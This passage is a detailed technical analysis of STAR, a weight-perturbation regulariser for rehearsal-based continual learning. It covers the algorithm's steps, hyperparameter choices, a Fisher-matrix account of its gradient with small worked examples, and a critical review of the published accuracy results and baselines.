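If later training moves the weights by no more than the radius d, in any direction, the loss L_FG at the new weights cannot exceed L_STAR(θ), because the maximum is taken over a set that includes those weights. This bound holds only for the examples in M*, and only if the search finds the true maximum. DPCL, an earlier method for online continual learning, also perturbed the weights, but with random noise.

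STAR compares the current network with a perturbed copy of itself, whereas EWC ties the weights to the values θ* they had at the end of an earlier task. L_STAR can therefore stay low even if predictions drift a little at every step, because each comparison starts from the current predictions. An example that the network has already forgotten drops out of M*. STAR makes it harder for later updates to cause forgetting, but only the rehearsal loss, which compares predictions with the true labels, can bring a forgotten example back.

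### The combined loss

Call the loss of the underlying rehearsal method, on the new batch and the buffer batch together, L_CL. STAR adds its own term with a weight λ:

L(θ) = L_CL(θ) + λL_STAR(θ).

The two terms have to be used together. L_STAR uses the labels only to select M*, so the network can't learn from it alone. A network whose outputs barely change with its weights would have a low L_STAR even if its predictions outside M* were poor.

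STAR can be used without knowing which task an example belongs to or when one task ends and the next begins. L_STAR uses only the current weights and a batch from the buffer with its stored class labels, which are all available at each training step. EWC needs the point where task A ends, because it then records θ* and estimates which weights mattered. The learning-rate schedule that Mirzadeh and colleagues used, with a lower rate for each later task, also relies on task boundaries. Reservoir sampling can fill the buffer without them, so STAR can be used on a stream that changes gradually or at unannounced moments, provided that the base method doesn't need boundaries either.

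### One training step

One step of the algorithm with learning rate η runs as follows, where the superscript (l) marks the part of a vector that belongs to layer l.

1. Draw a batch from the stream and a batch from the buffer. Keep the buffered examples x* that the network classifies correctly, together with its probabilities q(x*; θ).
2. For each layer, draw a small random starting change δ₀⁽ˡ⁾ from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a scale set by the layer's norm ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ and a small constant ε.
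3. Compute the gradient g of KL(q(x*; θ), q(x*; θ + δ₀)) with respect to the perturbed weights θ + δ₀.
4. Take one ascent step in each layer: δ⁽ˡ⁾ = δ₀⁽ˡ⁾ + γ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ g⁽ˡ⁾/‖g⁽ˡ⁾‖.
5. Compute the gradient of KL(q(x*; θ), q(x*; θ + δ)) with respect to θ + δ, and multiply it by λ.
6. Add the gradient of L_CL at the unperturbed weights θ. Call the total u.
7. Update the weights to θ − ηu.
8. Update the buffer with examples from the new batch.

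Steps 3 and 5 each add a gradient evaluation to the base method. The published pseudocode puts step 3 inside a loop over the layers, but one backward pass gives the gradients for all layers.

The filter in step 1 follows from the derivation, in which the network can forget only examples it currently classifies correctly. It also stops the regulariser from preserving wrong predictions. The buffer starts empty, and early in training the network classifies few buffered examples correctly, so the regulariser covers more examples as the network learns. The gradient does not account for changes in which examples pass the filter.

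**The random start.** At δ = 0, STAR compares the network with itself. The KL divergence is then zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero. Without the random start in step 2, step 4 would divide zero by zero. SAM has no such step because its inner maximisation follows the gradient of the training loss at θ, which is not zero as long as the network still has something to learn.

An example with a single weight shows how the noise solves this. Let w = 2, and let the probability of the correct class be 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is about 0.88. At δ = 0 the gradient of the KL divergence is zero. At δ₀ = 0.001 it is about 0.0001 and points away from w. Step 4 keeps only the gradient's direction, so its small size doesn't matter. With γ = 0.01, the step has length 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, which gives δ = 0.021. If the noise had been −0.001, the search would have gone to δ = −0.021. The noise therefore determines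 which side of w the search goes to, and in a model with millions of weights it also influences the search's initial direction.

Reimplementing STAR requires care with the scale of the noise. Eskandar and colleagues give the noise covariance as ε‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ times the identity matrix, but give no value for ε. Read literally, ε‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ is the variance of the noise on each weight. But their text describes the noise as proportional to the layer's norm, which would fit if ε‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ were the standard deviation. Under either reading, the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights in the layer.

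For a layer with a million weights and a norm of 10, γ = 0.01 gives an ascent step of length 0.1. For the noise to be at most a tenth of that length, ε must be at most about 10⁻⁶ if ε‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ is the standard deviation, or about 10⁻¹¹ if it is the variance. With a much larger ε, the noise would dominate the ascent step, and the method would become random perturbation with a small correction.

The objective has a single radius d for all the weights, but step 4 gives each layer its own radius, γ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖. Eskandar and colleagues adopt this layer-relative ball from AWP, for the same reasons. If we ignore the noise, the combined change across all layers has length γ‖θ‖.

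The two kinds of ball can produce quite different perturbations. Suppose two layers both have norm 10, and the gradient of the KL divergence has length 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. With γ = 0.01, STAR moves each layer by 0.1. A SAM step of the same total length, about 0.141, would move the first layer by 0.141 and the second by only 0.0014. STAR perturbs every layer by the same relative amount, which is a reasonable precaution if later tasks might move any layer. But part of its perturbation goes to layers where it changes the predictions little, so the result is further from the worst case for a ball with one overall radius.

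**The gradient for the update.** L_FG(θ, θ + δ) depends on the weights θ through the present predictions q(x*; θ), the point to which δ is added, and the inner search that finds δ. Step 5 differentiates only through the second. SAM also ignores the dependence of δ on θ, but the dependence through the present predictions arises only in STAR. STAR's formula treats these predictions as constants, so an implementation that follows it should compute q(x*; θ) once and block gradients through it.

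Eskandar and colleagues caution that, under this approximation, the update would merely reverse the ascent step if L_FG were linear in the weights, because the gradients in steps 3 and 5 would be equal. The method therefore relies on L_FG being non-linear. It is less clear than in SAM whether the gradient at θ + δ is a good guide for changing θ, because the KL divergence is lowest at θ.

### What the user has to set

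STAR adds two main settings to those of the base method, the relative radius γ and the weight λ. It also has a noise scale ε and a number of ascent steps, normally one. Eskandar and colleagues chose γ and λ by grid search on a validation set, separately for each base method, dataset and buffer size. They combined STAR with plain rehearsal, known as experience replay (ER), and with three more elaborate versions of it, ER-ACE, DER++ and X-DER. The datasets were CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, CIFAR-100 in five tasks of twenty, and miniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, in twenty tasks of five. Where the chosen values varied with buffer size, the table gives the range.

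| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | γ 0.01, λ 0.1 | γ 0.05, λ 0.05 | γ 0.01–0.05, λ 0.1 |
| ER-ACE | γ 0.01, λ 0.05–0.1 | γ 0.05, λ 0.05 | γ 0.01–0.05, λ 0.1 |
| DER++ | γ 0.05, λ 0.05 | γ 0.03, λ 0.1 | γ 0.005–0.01, λ 0.1 |
| X-DER | γ 0.001, λ 0.01 | γ 0.01–0.05, λ 0.05 | γ 0.001, λ 0.01 |

The radius γ ranges from 0.001 to 0.05 and the coefficient λ from 0.01 to 0.1. The largest radius is ten times the top of the range that worked well for AWP, and AWP already fitted its training data less well at 0.02. STAR can probably tolerate a larger radius because the perturbation affects only a term with a coefficient of at most 0.1, while the loss on the new task is computed at the unperturbed weights. In AWP, the perturbation affects the entire training loss.

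I see no simple rule behind the choices.

With plain rehearsal on miniImageNet, the chosen γ was 0.01 for a buffer of 1,000 images, 0.05 for 2,000 and 0.01 for 5,000, which looks more like noise in the search than an effect of buffer size. The settings also interact, because for small perturbations the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of their length. On CIFAR-10, the DER++ settings therefore make λL_STAR about 12,500 times larger than the X-DER settings would on the same network. A user with a new base method can't just copy a value from another row.

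AImageLab's *ER STAR*, a module in a public continual-learning library, combines plain rehearsal with what appears to be the same method. It defaults to one ascent step, γ = 0.05 and λ = 0.01. Eskandar and colleagues used λ values five to ten times larger with plain rehearsal, so running the module with its default settings would not reproduce their set-up.

Tuning is also hard to reconcile with continual learning, because a grid search that trains on the whole task sequence for each setting uses knowledge of later tasks, which a system learning from a live stream would not have. Many continual-learning experiments have this problem, but it matters more for a method whose best radius varies fiftyfold.

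### How the objective differs from SAM's

SAM searches for the weight change that raises the training loss most. STAR searches for the one that changes the predictions most, and a change in predictions counts even if it is an improvement. Suppose the network gives a buffered image of a cat a probability of 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and the perturbation ball contains two changes to the weights with these effects:

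| Weights | Probability of cat | Training loss | KL divergence from present predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present weights | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0 |
| First change | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Second change | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.19 |

SAM's inner maximisation would choose the second change, which more than doubles the loss, whereas STAR's would choose the first, which makes the network more accurate on this image.

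The regulariser penalises even weight changes that improve a prediction, because nobody knows in which direction later training will move the weights. If a small change δ raises the probability of cat sharply, the opposite change −δ will usually lower it sharply, and for small changes the KL divergence is nearly the same for both. A sharp change in either direction therefore suggests that the prediction is fragile. This argument weakens as the perturbation grows, because δ and −δ can then have quite different effects.

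The penalty still lets the network improve on old examples. STAR recomputes the current predictions at every step, so the rehearsal loss can raise the probability of cat from 0.6 to 0.9 over many updates. STAR discourages weights at which a small change would alter the predictions. The network will probably lose some plasticity, though, because new tasks have to change the same weights, and a network whose outputs are less sensitive to its weights may need larger updates to learn.

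STAR also stays closer to ordinary training on the new task than SAM does. SAM replaces the training gradient with one computed at the perturbed weights, so the perturbation affects everything the network learns. STAR keeps the ordinary gradient and adds a second one from the buffered examples, and setting λ to zero recovers the base method.

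## What the worst-case prediction loss measures and how good its gradient is

Eskandar and colleagues minimise the worst-case KL divergence without working out what kind of flatness it measures. The analysis below, which is not theirs, combines standard results about the Fisher matrix with calculations on networks of one or two weights. It suggests that the loss measures how strongly the predictions change when the weights move in the most sensitive direction, which is a sensible quantity to measure. The gradient STAR uses to reduce this loss is much less convincing.

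### The KL divergence to second order

For one input x, the KL divergence and its gradient are both zero at δ = 0, which is why STAR needs a random start. The first term that survives in the expansion around that point is quadratic:

KL(q(x; θ), q(x; θ + δ)) ≈ ½δᵀFδ.

Here F is the Fisher matrix. Write ∇log q(y) for the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the log-probability that the network gives to class y. Then

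F = E[∇log q(y) ∇log q(y)ᵀ],

where the average runs over classes y sampled from the network's own predicted probabilities. For any direction v of unit length, vᵀFv is the mean squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the weights move along v. The true labels play no part. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, uses this expansion to explain an optimiser that measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions. KL divergence is not symmetric, but Martens notes that both orders of its arguments have the same second-order term, so the formula applies to STAR's order too.

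STAR sums the divergence over the buffered examples in M*, so its F is the sum of their Fisher matrices. Among all changes of length at most d, the quadratic is largest when δ has length d and lies along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue:

L_STAR ≈ ½d²λmax(F).

Within the radius where the quadratic holds, reducing the STAR loss therefore means reducing the largest eigenvalue of F.

SAM's inner maximisation differs from STAR's. *Gradient-Energy Guided Block-Wise Perturbations for Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) points out that SAM's ascent step is the best one only for the linear part of the loss and that, to second order, the best perturbation depends on both the gradient and the curvature. The KL divergence has no linear part, so curvature alone determines STAR's worst case.

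The formula assumes a single ball with radius d, whereas the algorithm uses a separate radius γ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖ for each layer. If we ignore interactions between layers, the maximum becomes

½γ² Σ ‖θ⁽ˡ⁾‖² λmax(F⁽ˡ⁾), summing over the layers l,

where F⁽ˡ⁾ is the block of F that belongs to layer l. Each layer's curvature now counts in proportion to the layer's squared norm. Rescaling one layer against the next therefore leaves every term as it was.

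### One ascent step as one round of power iteration

The gradient of ½δᵀFδ at a small random start δ₀ is Fδ₀. STAR's ascent step rescales this vector to the chosen length, so apart from the noise it computes

δ ≈ d Fδ₀/‖Fδ₀‖.

This is one round of power iteration, a standard method for finding the top eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue. Multiplying by F scales the component of δ₀ along each eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue, so repeated rounds turn the vector towards the top eigenvector. One backward pass computes Fδ₀ without constructing F, which would be far too large.

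Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, had used the same technique on inputs. Their method finds the small change to an image that most alters the network's prediction, then trains the network to be less sensitive to that change. The gradient is again zero at the unperturbed point, so they also started from a tiny random vector, and they identified the step as power iteration. Using more than one round brought no substantial improvement. On CIFAR-10 with all the labels, the test error was 6.67% for the baseline, 6.30% with random perturbations of the images and 5.81% with the worst-case ones. Miyato and colleagues explain the difference partly by the eigenvalues: random perturbations penalise their sum, while the worst-case search penalises the largest.

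How close one round comes to the worst case depends on the other eigenvalues. Suppose F has the same curvatures as the earlier 1,000-weight network, with one eigenvalue of 100 and 999 of 1. A random perturbation reaches about 1% of the largest possible KL divergence. If the random start has equal components along all the eigenvectors, one round raises this to 91%. With a million weights, one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest 1, one round would reach only 2%, because the many small components together outweigh the large one.

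Real classifiers are probably closer to the favourable case. Martens notes that the rank of F is limited by the number of examples. For ten classes, each example contributes at most nine non-zero eigenvalues, so a batch of 32 gives at most 288, however many weights the network has. Multiplying by F removes the part of the random start that has no effect on these predictions. Few of the remaining eigenvalues are likely to be large. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers* (2019) describes earlier work on small networks in which the Hessian had about one outlying eigenvalue per class, well above a continuous bulk of small ones. If F had ten outliers, at 10, 20, ..., 100, and no other non-zero eigenvalues, one round from an even start would reach 79% of the maximum. An uneven start could do better or worse.

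STAR's search is still harder than the one in virtual adversarial training, because it must find a single weight perturbation δ for the whole buffer batch rather than a separate perturbation for each image.

The quadratic has the same value at δ and −δ, so the random start also determines which end of an eigenvector the search reaches. The end it reaches strongly affects the gradient that STAR then computes.

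### When the Fisher matrix and the Hessian agree

The quadratic estimate of forgetting uses the Hessian H of the old loss. STAR instead reduces the largest eigenvalue of F, so its relevance to forgetting depends partly on how similar F and H are.

Write zⱼ for the score that the network gives class j before the softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the Hessian splits into two parts:

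H = F + R, with R = Σ (qⱼ − 1[y = j]) ∇²zⱼ,

where the sum runs over the examples and, for each, over the classes j. F reflects how fast the scores change when the weights move. R reflects how the scores themselves curve, weighted by the errors in the predicted probabilities. Martens gives this decomposition in a more general form. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, bound the difference between H and F by a quantity that shrinks with the prediction errors and vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly.

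F also vanishes at a perfect fit, so a good fit doesn't by itself make R small relative to F. With two classes and probability p on the correct one, F carries a factor p(1 − p) and R a factor 1 − p, which become nearly equal as p approaches 1. For R to be relatively small, the scores also have to change quickly with the weights compared with how much they curve.

A network with two weights, u and v, shows both cases. Let its score be uv, so that it gives class 1 probability σ(uv) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘᵛ). The sharpest direction of F is (1, 1) whenever u = v.

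| Weights and true class | Probability of true class | F along (1, 1) | H along (1, 1) | H along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = v = 1, class 1 | 0.73 | 0.393 | 0.124 | 0.269 |
| u = v = 2, class 1 | 0.98 | 0.141 | 0.123 | 0.018 |
| u = v = 2, class 2 | 0.02 | 0.141 | 1.123 | −0.982 |

In the middle row, where the network fits the example well, F and H have the same sharpest direction and similar largest eigenvalues. At u = v = 1, the prediction is correct but uncertain, and the sharpest direction of H is (1, −1), along which F is zero. In the last row, the network is confidently wrong. F is the same as in the middle row because it does not depend on the label, but the largest eigenvalue of H is eight times that of F.

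Measurements on real networks are fairly encouraging. In *On the interplay between noise and curvature*, Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019) trained five small architectures on three image datasets, shrinking the images to 7 × 7 grey pixels so that they could compute the matrices exactly. F and H pointed in different directions at the start of training but soon became closely aligned and similar in scale. Their bound on the difference between F and H uses a divergence that tracks the loss poorly, because one example with a very low probability for its true class can make the divergence large, as in the last row of the table.

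The Hessian and F agree best on their largest eigenvalues, which are the ones that matter for a worst-case search. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) split the Hessian of a trained network into the same two parts. Removing the part that equals F eliminated the outlying eigenvalues, while removing the other part greatly shrank the bulk. *On progressive sharpening, flat minima and generalisation* (2023) cites further experiments in which the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices stayed close throughout training.

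STAR and SAM therefore penalise similar things on the same well-fitted examples. STAR's examples are usually well fitted, since it keeps only correctly classified ones from a buffer that the network trains on repeatedly. Some may still be poorly fitted, because with 100 classes the network can classify an example correctly while giving the correct class a probability far below one half. SAM applies to its whole training loss, which can include a new task that the network hasn't yet learned. On such a task the gradient g is large, and the linear term ρ‖g‖ can easily outweigh the curvature term.

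### The same matrix in elastic weight consolidation

To second order, the KL divergence between the network's old and new predictions is ½ΔᵀFΔ. Chaudhry and colleagues show that EWC's penalty approximates this divergence using only the diagonal of F. EWC and STAR therefore start from the same quadratic. EWC uses it to keep Δ small, whereas STAR tries to reduce the largest eigenvalue of F while the network is training and does not restrict Δ.

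EWC also simplifies F much more than STAR does, by keeping only its diagonal. With u = v = 1 in the two-weight network, changing the weights by (0.1, −0.1) moves the score from 1 to 0.99, while (0.1, 0.1) moves it to 1.21. A diagonal F penalises both changes equally. The full F gives the first change no penalty and the second twice the diagonal penalty. STAR's gradients use the full matrix for the current batch, including the interactions between weights.

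Implementations of EWC estimate even the diagonal of the Fisher information differently, and van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, found that this affects the results. On CIFAR-10 split into five tasks, with the task identity given at test time, accuracy was 69.5% without EWC, 83.3% with EWC using the common shortcut of considering only each example's true class, and 84.9% with EWC averaging over all classes, as the definition requires. Averaging over all classes for just 500 examples gave 84.6%, so using fewer examples reduced accuracy less than using only the true class. STAR avoids the shortcut because its KL divergence already includes every class.

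### The gradient that STAR leaves out

The quadratic picture also shows what happens in the outer minimisation. The weights θ determine both sets of predictions that the KL divergence compares, the present ones at θ and the perturbed ones at θ + δ. Hold δ fixed and differentiate through each in turn. For small δ:

- through the perturbed predictions, the gradient is Fδ plus terms of order ‖δ‖²;
- through the present predictions, it is −Fδ plus terms of order ‖δ‖².

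The two large terms cancel, leaving ½∇(δᵀFδ), the rate at which the curvature along δ changes as θ moves. This is the useful part because it points towards weights where the predictions are more sensitive, so stepping against it leads towards flatter regions.

STAR treats the present predictions as constants, so it keeps only the first line, and the large term Fδ stays in.

The cancellation occurs because updating θ moves θ and θ + δ by the same amount. STAR's gradient would bring the perturbed network back towards the present predictions if it were applied to θ + δ alone, but applying it to θ leaves the gap between the two networks' predictions unchanged to leading order.

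The reversal that Eskandar and colleagues warned of for a linear loss therefore also occurs for a quadratic loss. If δ lies along the top eigenvector of F, then Fδ equals λmax(F)δ, and the update points directly opposite to δ.

SAM doesn't have this problem. It ignores only the dependence of δ on θ, which would not matter if its inner search were exact. Ignoring the dependence through the present predictions matters even with an exact search, because those predictions are part of the objective. SAM's gradient is also dominated by the ordinary gradient. *Gradient Perturbation* (2026) treats it as the ordinary gradient plus a curvature-dependent perturbation, so even a poor perturbation leaves a step that reduces the training loss. STAR's regulariser has no ordinary gradient of its own, so Fδ is its leading term.

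Virtual adversarial training uses both of STAR's shortcuts and still improves accuracy, but it perturbs the image, not the weights. The two predictions it compares are therefore for different inputs, and one weight update can change them by different amounts, even to leading order. Its success is thus only limited evidence for using the same shortcuts in STAR.

### A network with one weight

If the network has a single weight θ = 1 and gives the correct class probability σ(θ) ≈ 0.731, the Fisher matrix is the single number σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) ≈ 0.197. For a perturbation of 0.5 in either direction, the quadratic estimate of the KL divergence is ½ × 0.197 × 0.25 ≈ 0.0246. The table gives the exact values, along with the gradients for a fixed δ.

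| | δ = −0.5 | δ = +0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.0263 | 0.0226 | 0.0245 |
| Exact gradient | −0.0103 | −0.0118 | −0.0110 |
| STAR's gradient | −0.1086 | +0.0865 | −0.0110 |

Training steps against the gradient, so a negative gradient raises θ and makes the network more confident. This also makes its predictions less sensitive to the weight, since σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)) falls from 0.197 at θ = 1 to 0.105 at θ = 2. The exact gradient is negative for both perturbations. STAR's gradient is also negative for δ = −0.5, but about ten times too large in magnitude. For δ = +0.5 it is about seven times too large and has the wrong sign, so the step would make the network less confident and its predictions more sensitive to the weight. The true worst case is δ = −0.5, but the random start leads the search to δ = +0.5 about half the time.

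STAR's gradient is exactly right when averaged over both signs of δ, because the term it leaves out, −Fδ, changes sign with δ and cancels. Each update can be thought of as a useful step of −0.011 plus a step of about 0.098 in a random direction.

The kicks matter more at realistic perturbation sizes, because the useful part of the gradient shrinks with the square of the radius but the kick only in proportion to it. A perturbation of half the weight is ten times the largest relative radius Eskandar and colleagues used. At δ = ±0.05 the exact gradient is about −0.00011 and STAR's is about ±0.0098, roughly 86 times larger. If the kicks were independent from step to step, it would take about 7,500 steps for their average to become as small as the useful part. In the published CIFAR-10 set-up, with 10,000 images per task, batches of 32 and 50 epochs, a task lasts about 15,600 steps. Averaging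 over a task is therefore plausible in principle, but a task has only about twice as many steps as needed.

The table holds the size of δ fixed, but STAR's layer-relative radius, γ‖θ‖, grows with the weight. If the perturbation is always half the weight, the worst-case KL divergence at θ = 1 rises with θ at a rate of about 0.044. Exactly minimising the relative objective would then lower θ, whereas following either average in the table would raise it. STAR ignores the radius's dependence on θ when computing the gradient, as AWP does.

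### From one weight to a deep network

The example shows that STAR's gradient can have the wrong sign on a given step, even when the ascent step reaches the edge of the ball and the quadratic estimate is accurate. The general formula implies the same for deep networks, because for small δ the gradient is mostly Fδ, whose sign depends on the noise.

The average is reassuring, however, only because the score is the weight itself. In any network the kicks from δ and −δ cancel, but when the scores curve as functions of the weights, freezing the present predictions also leaves an error that doesn't change sign with δ. This error is of order ‖δ‖², the same order as the useful part of the gradient. Consider small perturbations along the sharpest direction in the two-weight network. At u = v = 1.32, where the correct class has probability 0.85, descending the exact gradient increases the weights,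 while descending the average of STAR's gradients decreases them. At u = v = 1 the average has the correct sign but is nearly twice as large as it should be. Averaging over many steps therefore doesn't guarantee progress towards flatter weights in a deep network.

In other ways the one-weight example is probably too pessimistic. With only one weight, the kick and the useful step have to share a dimension. In a deep network the kick lies mostly along the sharpest direction of F, while the change that would reduce the curvature may lie largely in other directions, where the kick does not interfere. The rehearsal loss also pulls the weights back after a kick, most strongly along sharp directions if F and H agree.

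Random kicks along the sharpest direction might even help. Through the rehearsal loss, they could have an effect similar to SAM's jumps across a valley, even if STAR's own gradient carried no information about flatness. This is only a hypothesis, but if it is right, STAR is closer to adding noise in a useful direction than to minimising a worst-case loss.

The one-weight network also has only one way to become flatter, which is to become more confident. A deep network can instead reduce how strongly its scores depend on the weights. Becoming more confident is the less attractive option, and Cha and colleagues widened minima by discouraging overconfident predictions. A low F on the buffer doesn't show which of the two changes made the network flatter.

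A direct test would be to let the gradient flow through the present predictions as well. This removes the term Fδ and, for a fixed δ, gives the exact gradient. It should add little computation, because the base method already runs a backward pass at θ, which the extra term could share if both losses use the same buffer batch. Eskandar and colleagues compared several versions of their loss but not this one. If this version performed worse than the published one, that would suggest that the kicks are useful.

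## STAR's results, ablations and weak points

Despite the doubts about its gradient, STAR raised average accuracy in 35 of the 36 class-incremental settings that Eskandar and colleagues tried. They used a ResNet-18 image classifier for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and an EfficientNet-B2 for miniImageNet, and averaged each STAR result over five random seeds.

STAR was added to plain rehearsal and to three methods that extend rehearsal. ER-ACE computes separate losses for new and buffered examples. DER++ stores the network's earlier outputs alongside each buffered image and penalises departures from them. X-DER also updates these stored outputs as new classes arrive and prepares the network for future tasks.

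### Accuracy

The table gives the gain from STAR in percentage points, at three buffer sizes for each dataset.

| Base method | CIFAR-10 (100, 200, 500 images) | CIFAR-100 (200, 500, 2,000) | miniImageNet (1,000, 2,000, 5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 15.1, 14.5, 13.0 | 5.3, 10.0, 7.9 | 3.5, 0.2, 1.7 |
| ER-ACE | 7.7, 6.3, 4.3 | 1.2, 2.2, 1.7 | 3.1, 2.3, 3.1 |
| DER++ | 4.1, 3.7, 3.8 | 2.5, 2.6, 1.2 | 4.4, 4.8, 2.9 |
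| X-DER | 6.1, 7.5, 4.4 | 0.9, −1.0, 0.6 | 1.4, 1.6, 2.7 |

STAR's largest gain came with plain rehearsal on CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images, where it raised accuracy from 36.39% to 51.5% but more than doubled training time. With 200 stored images and STAR, plain rehearsal reached 59.3%, slightly above the 57.74% it reached with 500 images and no STAR.

On both CIFAR datasets, the strongest baseline gained least from STAR. X-DER was the best of the four baselines on CIFAR-100, and STAR barely changed its results. The only fall was for X-DER with 500 images, from 48.53% to 47.56%. The smaller gains would be expected if the better methods already prevent some of the forgetting that STAR targets. The pattern does not hold on miniImageNet, where DER++ gained most and plain rehearsal with 2,000 images gained almost nothing.

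Eskandar and colleagues report that STAR does especially well with small buffers, and suggest this is because it stabilises predictions whether or not an image later leaves the buffer. The results only partly support the claim about small buffers. Gains on CIFAR-10 tend to shrink as the buffer grows, but plain rehearsal on CIFAR-100 gained least with the smallest buffer, and X-DER on miniImageNet gained most with the largest.

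### Copied baselines and an independent check

Eskandar and colleagues took the baseline accuracies from earlier papers instead of running the baselines. Their figures for plain rehearsal match those in *DualHSIC* (2023), which proposes a rival add-on and shares two authors with STAR. The DualHSIC experiments averaged three runs and split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes, but Eskandar and colleagues describe five tasks of twenty. If their own runs used five tasks, the comparison would unfairly favour STAR, because a network usually forgets less over fewer tasks.

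The description is probably a slip, because an independent group using ten tasks got similar results. In *Forget Less, Retain More*, Alssum, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) added STAR to plain rehearsal on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, whose 200 classes were split into ten tasks. They also tested their own regulariser, information maximisation, which rewards confident predictions on single images and varied predictions across a batch. It needs only the network's outputs on the new batch, so it takes much less computation than STAR. The table shows average accuracy.

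| Method | CIFAR-100 (500, 1,000, 2,000 images) | Tiny ImageNet (1,000, 2,000, 4,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rehearsal | 21.6, 29.6, 36.3 | 13.3, 18.0, 25.2 |
| With STAR | 28.6, 36.9, 46.6 | 16.8, 23.2, 26.3 |
| With information maximisation | 33.6, 39.8, 46.2 | 21.6, 27.0, 32.1 |
| With both | 34.7, 43.4, 48.8 | 25.8, 26.1, 34.7 |

On CIFAR-100, Eskandar and colleagues had reported 29.64% with 500 images and 44.65% with 2,000, close to Alssum and colleagues' figures. This is good evidence that the gain over plain rehearsal is real, since Alssum and colleagues were promoting a competing method and had no reason to favour STAR. With 500 images, they also trained both versions at the same learning rate, so the seven-point gain didn't come from retuning it.

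Their own regulariser did better than STAR in five of the six settings, though this result counts for a little less because they designed it. Adding STAR to it improved results further in five of the six, so the two methods probably have different effects. However, plain rehearsal with STAR still scored below DER, a simpler relative of DER++. DER reached 33.6%, 42.6% and 51.9% on CIFAR-100 without any regulariser.

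Other baselines are less certain. On CIFAR-10, Eskandar and colleagues list X-DER at 52.75%, 58.48% and 64.77%, while the DualHSIC paper lists it at 59.29%, 65.19% and 68.10%. Against the higher figures, STAR's gains of four to seven points shrink to about one point or less, and with 100 images become a small loss. On CIFAR-100 with 500 images, the DualHSIC paper lists a lower figure for X-DER, 44.62%, which would turn STAR's only reported loss into a gain of almost three points.

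The STAR paper reports the accuracy of DER++ on CIFAR-10 with a 100-image buffer as 57.65%, 57.52% and 55.36% in different tables. STAR's gain over DER++ in this setting is between 4.1 and 6.4 points, depending on which figure is used.

Part of the gain may also come from tuning. The settings Eskandar and colleagues list for the STAR runs include the learning rate and, for DER++, the coefficients of its own two loss terms. Copied baseline results can't benefit from a new search over these settings.

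Some results also vary a lot between runs. For plain rehearsal with STAR on CIFAR-10 with 100 stored images, the standard deviation was 6.28 points, against 1.23 for the copied baseline. Over five runs, the standard error of the mean is about 2.8 points, so the 15-point gain is clearly not noise, but its size is uncertain by several points. In many of the CIFAR-100 settings where STAR gains about one point, the spread is as large as the gain, so those gains may be noise.

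### Rival add-ons, and smoothness in inputs or in weights

Eskandar and colleagues compared STAR with five other add-ons to ER-ACE and DER++. STAR had the highest accuracy in 12 of 18 settings, including all six on CIFAR-10. DualHSIC and LiDER did better in the rest, mostly on miniImageNet with larger buffers.

DualHSIC makes the network's internal representations of buffered images depend less on image details and more on labels, and encourages old and new tasks to share features. With ER-ACE, it beat STAR on CIFAR-100 with 200 buffered images (30.97% against 30.38%) and on miniImageNet with 2,000 and 5,000. But the STAR paper mostly reports lower figures for DualHSIC than the original paper does. For DER++ on CIFAR-10 with 100 buffered images, the STAR paper gives DualHSIC 58.90% and the original gives 64.98%, from the same baseline of 57.65%. On the original figures, DualHSIC beats STAR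 in eight of the nine DER++ settings and three of the nine ER-ACE settings. The claim that STAR is generally the best add-on therefore depends on which paper's DualHSIC figures are used.

*On the Effectiveness of Lipschitz-Driven Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (Bonicelli, Boschini and colleagues, 2022) introduces LiDER. A network that trains repeatedly on a few stored images tends to fit them too tightly, so its decision boundaries close in around those images and erode elsewhere. LiDER counters this by limiting each layer's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the layer's output can change for a given change in its input. With DER++ on miniImageNet and 5,000 stored images, LiDER reached 35.04%, compared with 33.36% for STAR.

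Bonicelli and colleagues stress that smoothness in inputs and flatness in weights are different properties, even though the same mathematical tools describe both. The earlier two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² shows this if its output becomes uvx for input x. Changing the input has the same effect at (u, v) = (1, 1) as at (10, 0.1), but the largest Hessian eigenvalue is about fifty times larger at the second point.

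Bonicelli and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether one property brings the other. In their own tests, networks trained with LiDER withstood random changes to the weights better and had a smaller sum of Hessian eigenvalues. One reason may be that LiDER limits each layer separately. One of its two loss terms is roughly the average squared norm of the layers. In the two-weight network this is ½(u² + v²), half the largest Hessian eigenvalue. The term would therefore be lower at (1, 1) than at (10, 0.1), although both have the same smoothness in x. Real networks are more complicated, but this suggests that LiDER and STAR overlap more than their descriptions imply.

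Flatness alone doesn't guarantee better rehearsal. A rival add-on, the "stable" training regime of Mirzadeh and colleagues, reaches flat minima through ordinary training choices, but adding it to DER++ on miniImageNet lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 6.2 points. The regime may have drawbacks, such as slower learning of new tasks, that outweigh the benefit of a flatter solution.

### What the ablations isolate

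Eskandar and colleagues removed parts of STAR in turn, using DER++ on CIFAR-10. They replaced the worst-case perturbation with a random one of the same size, and computed the loss on all buffered examples instead of only the correctly classified ones.

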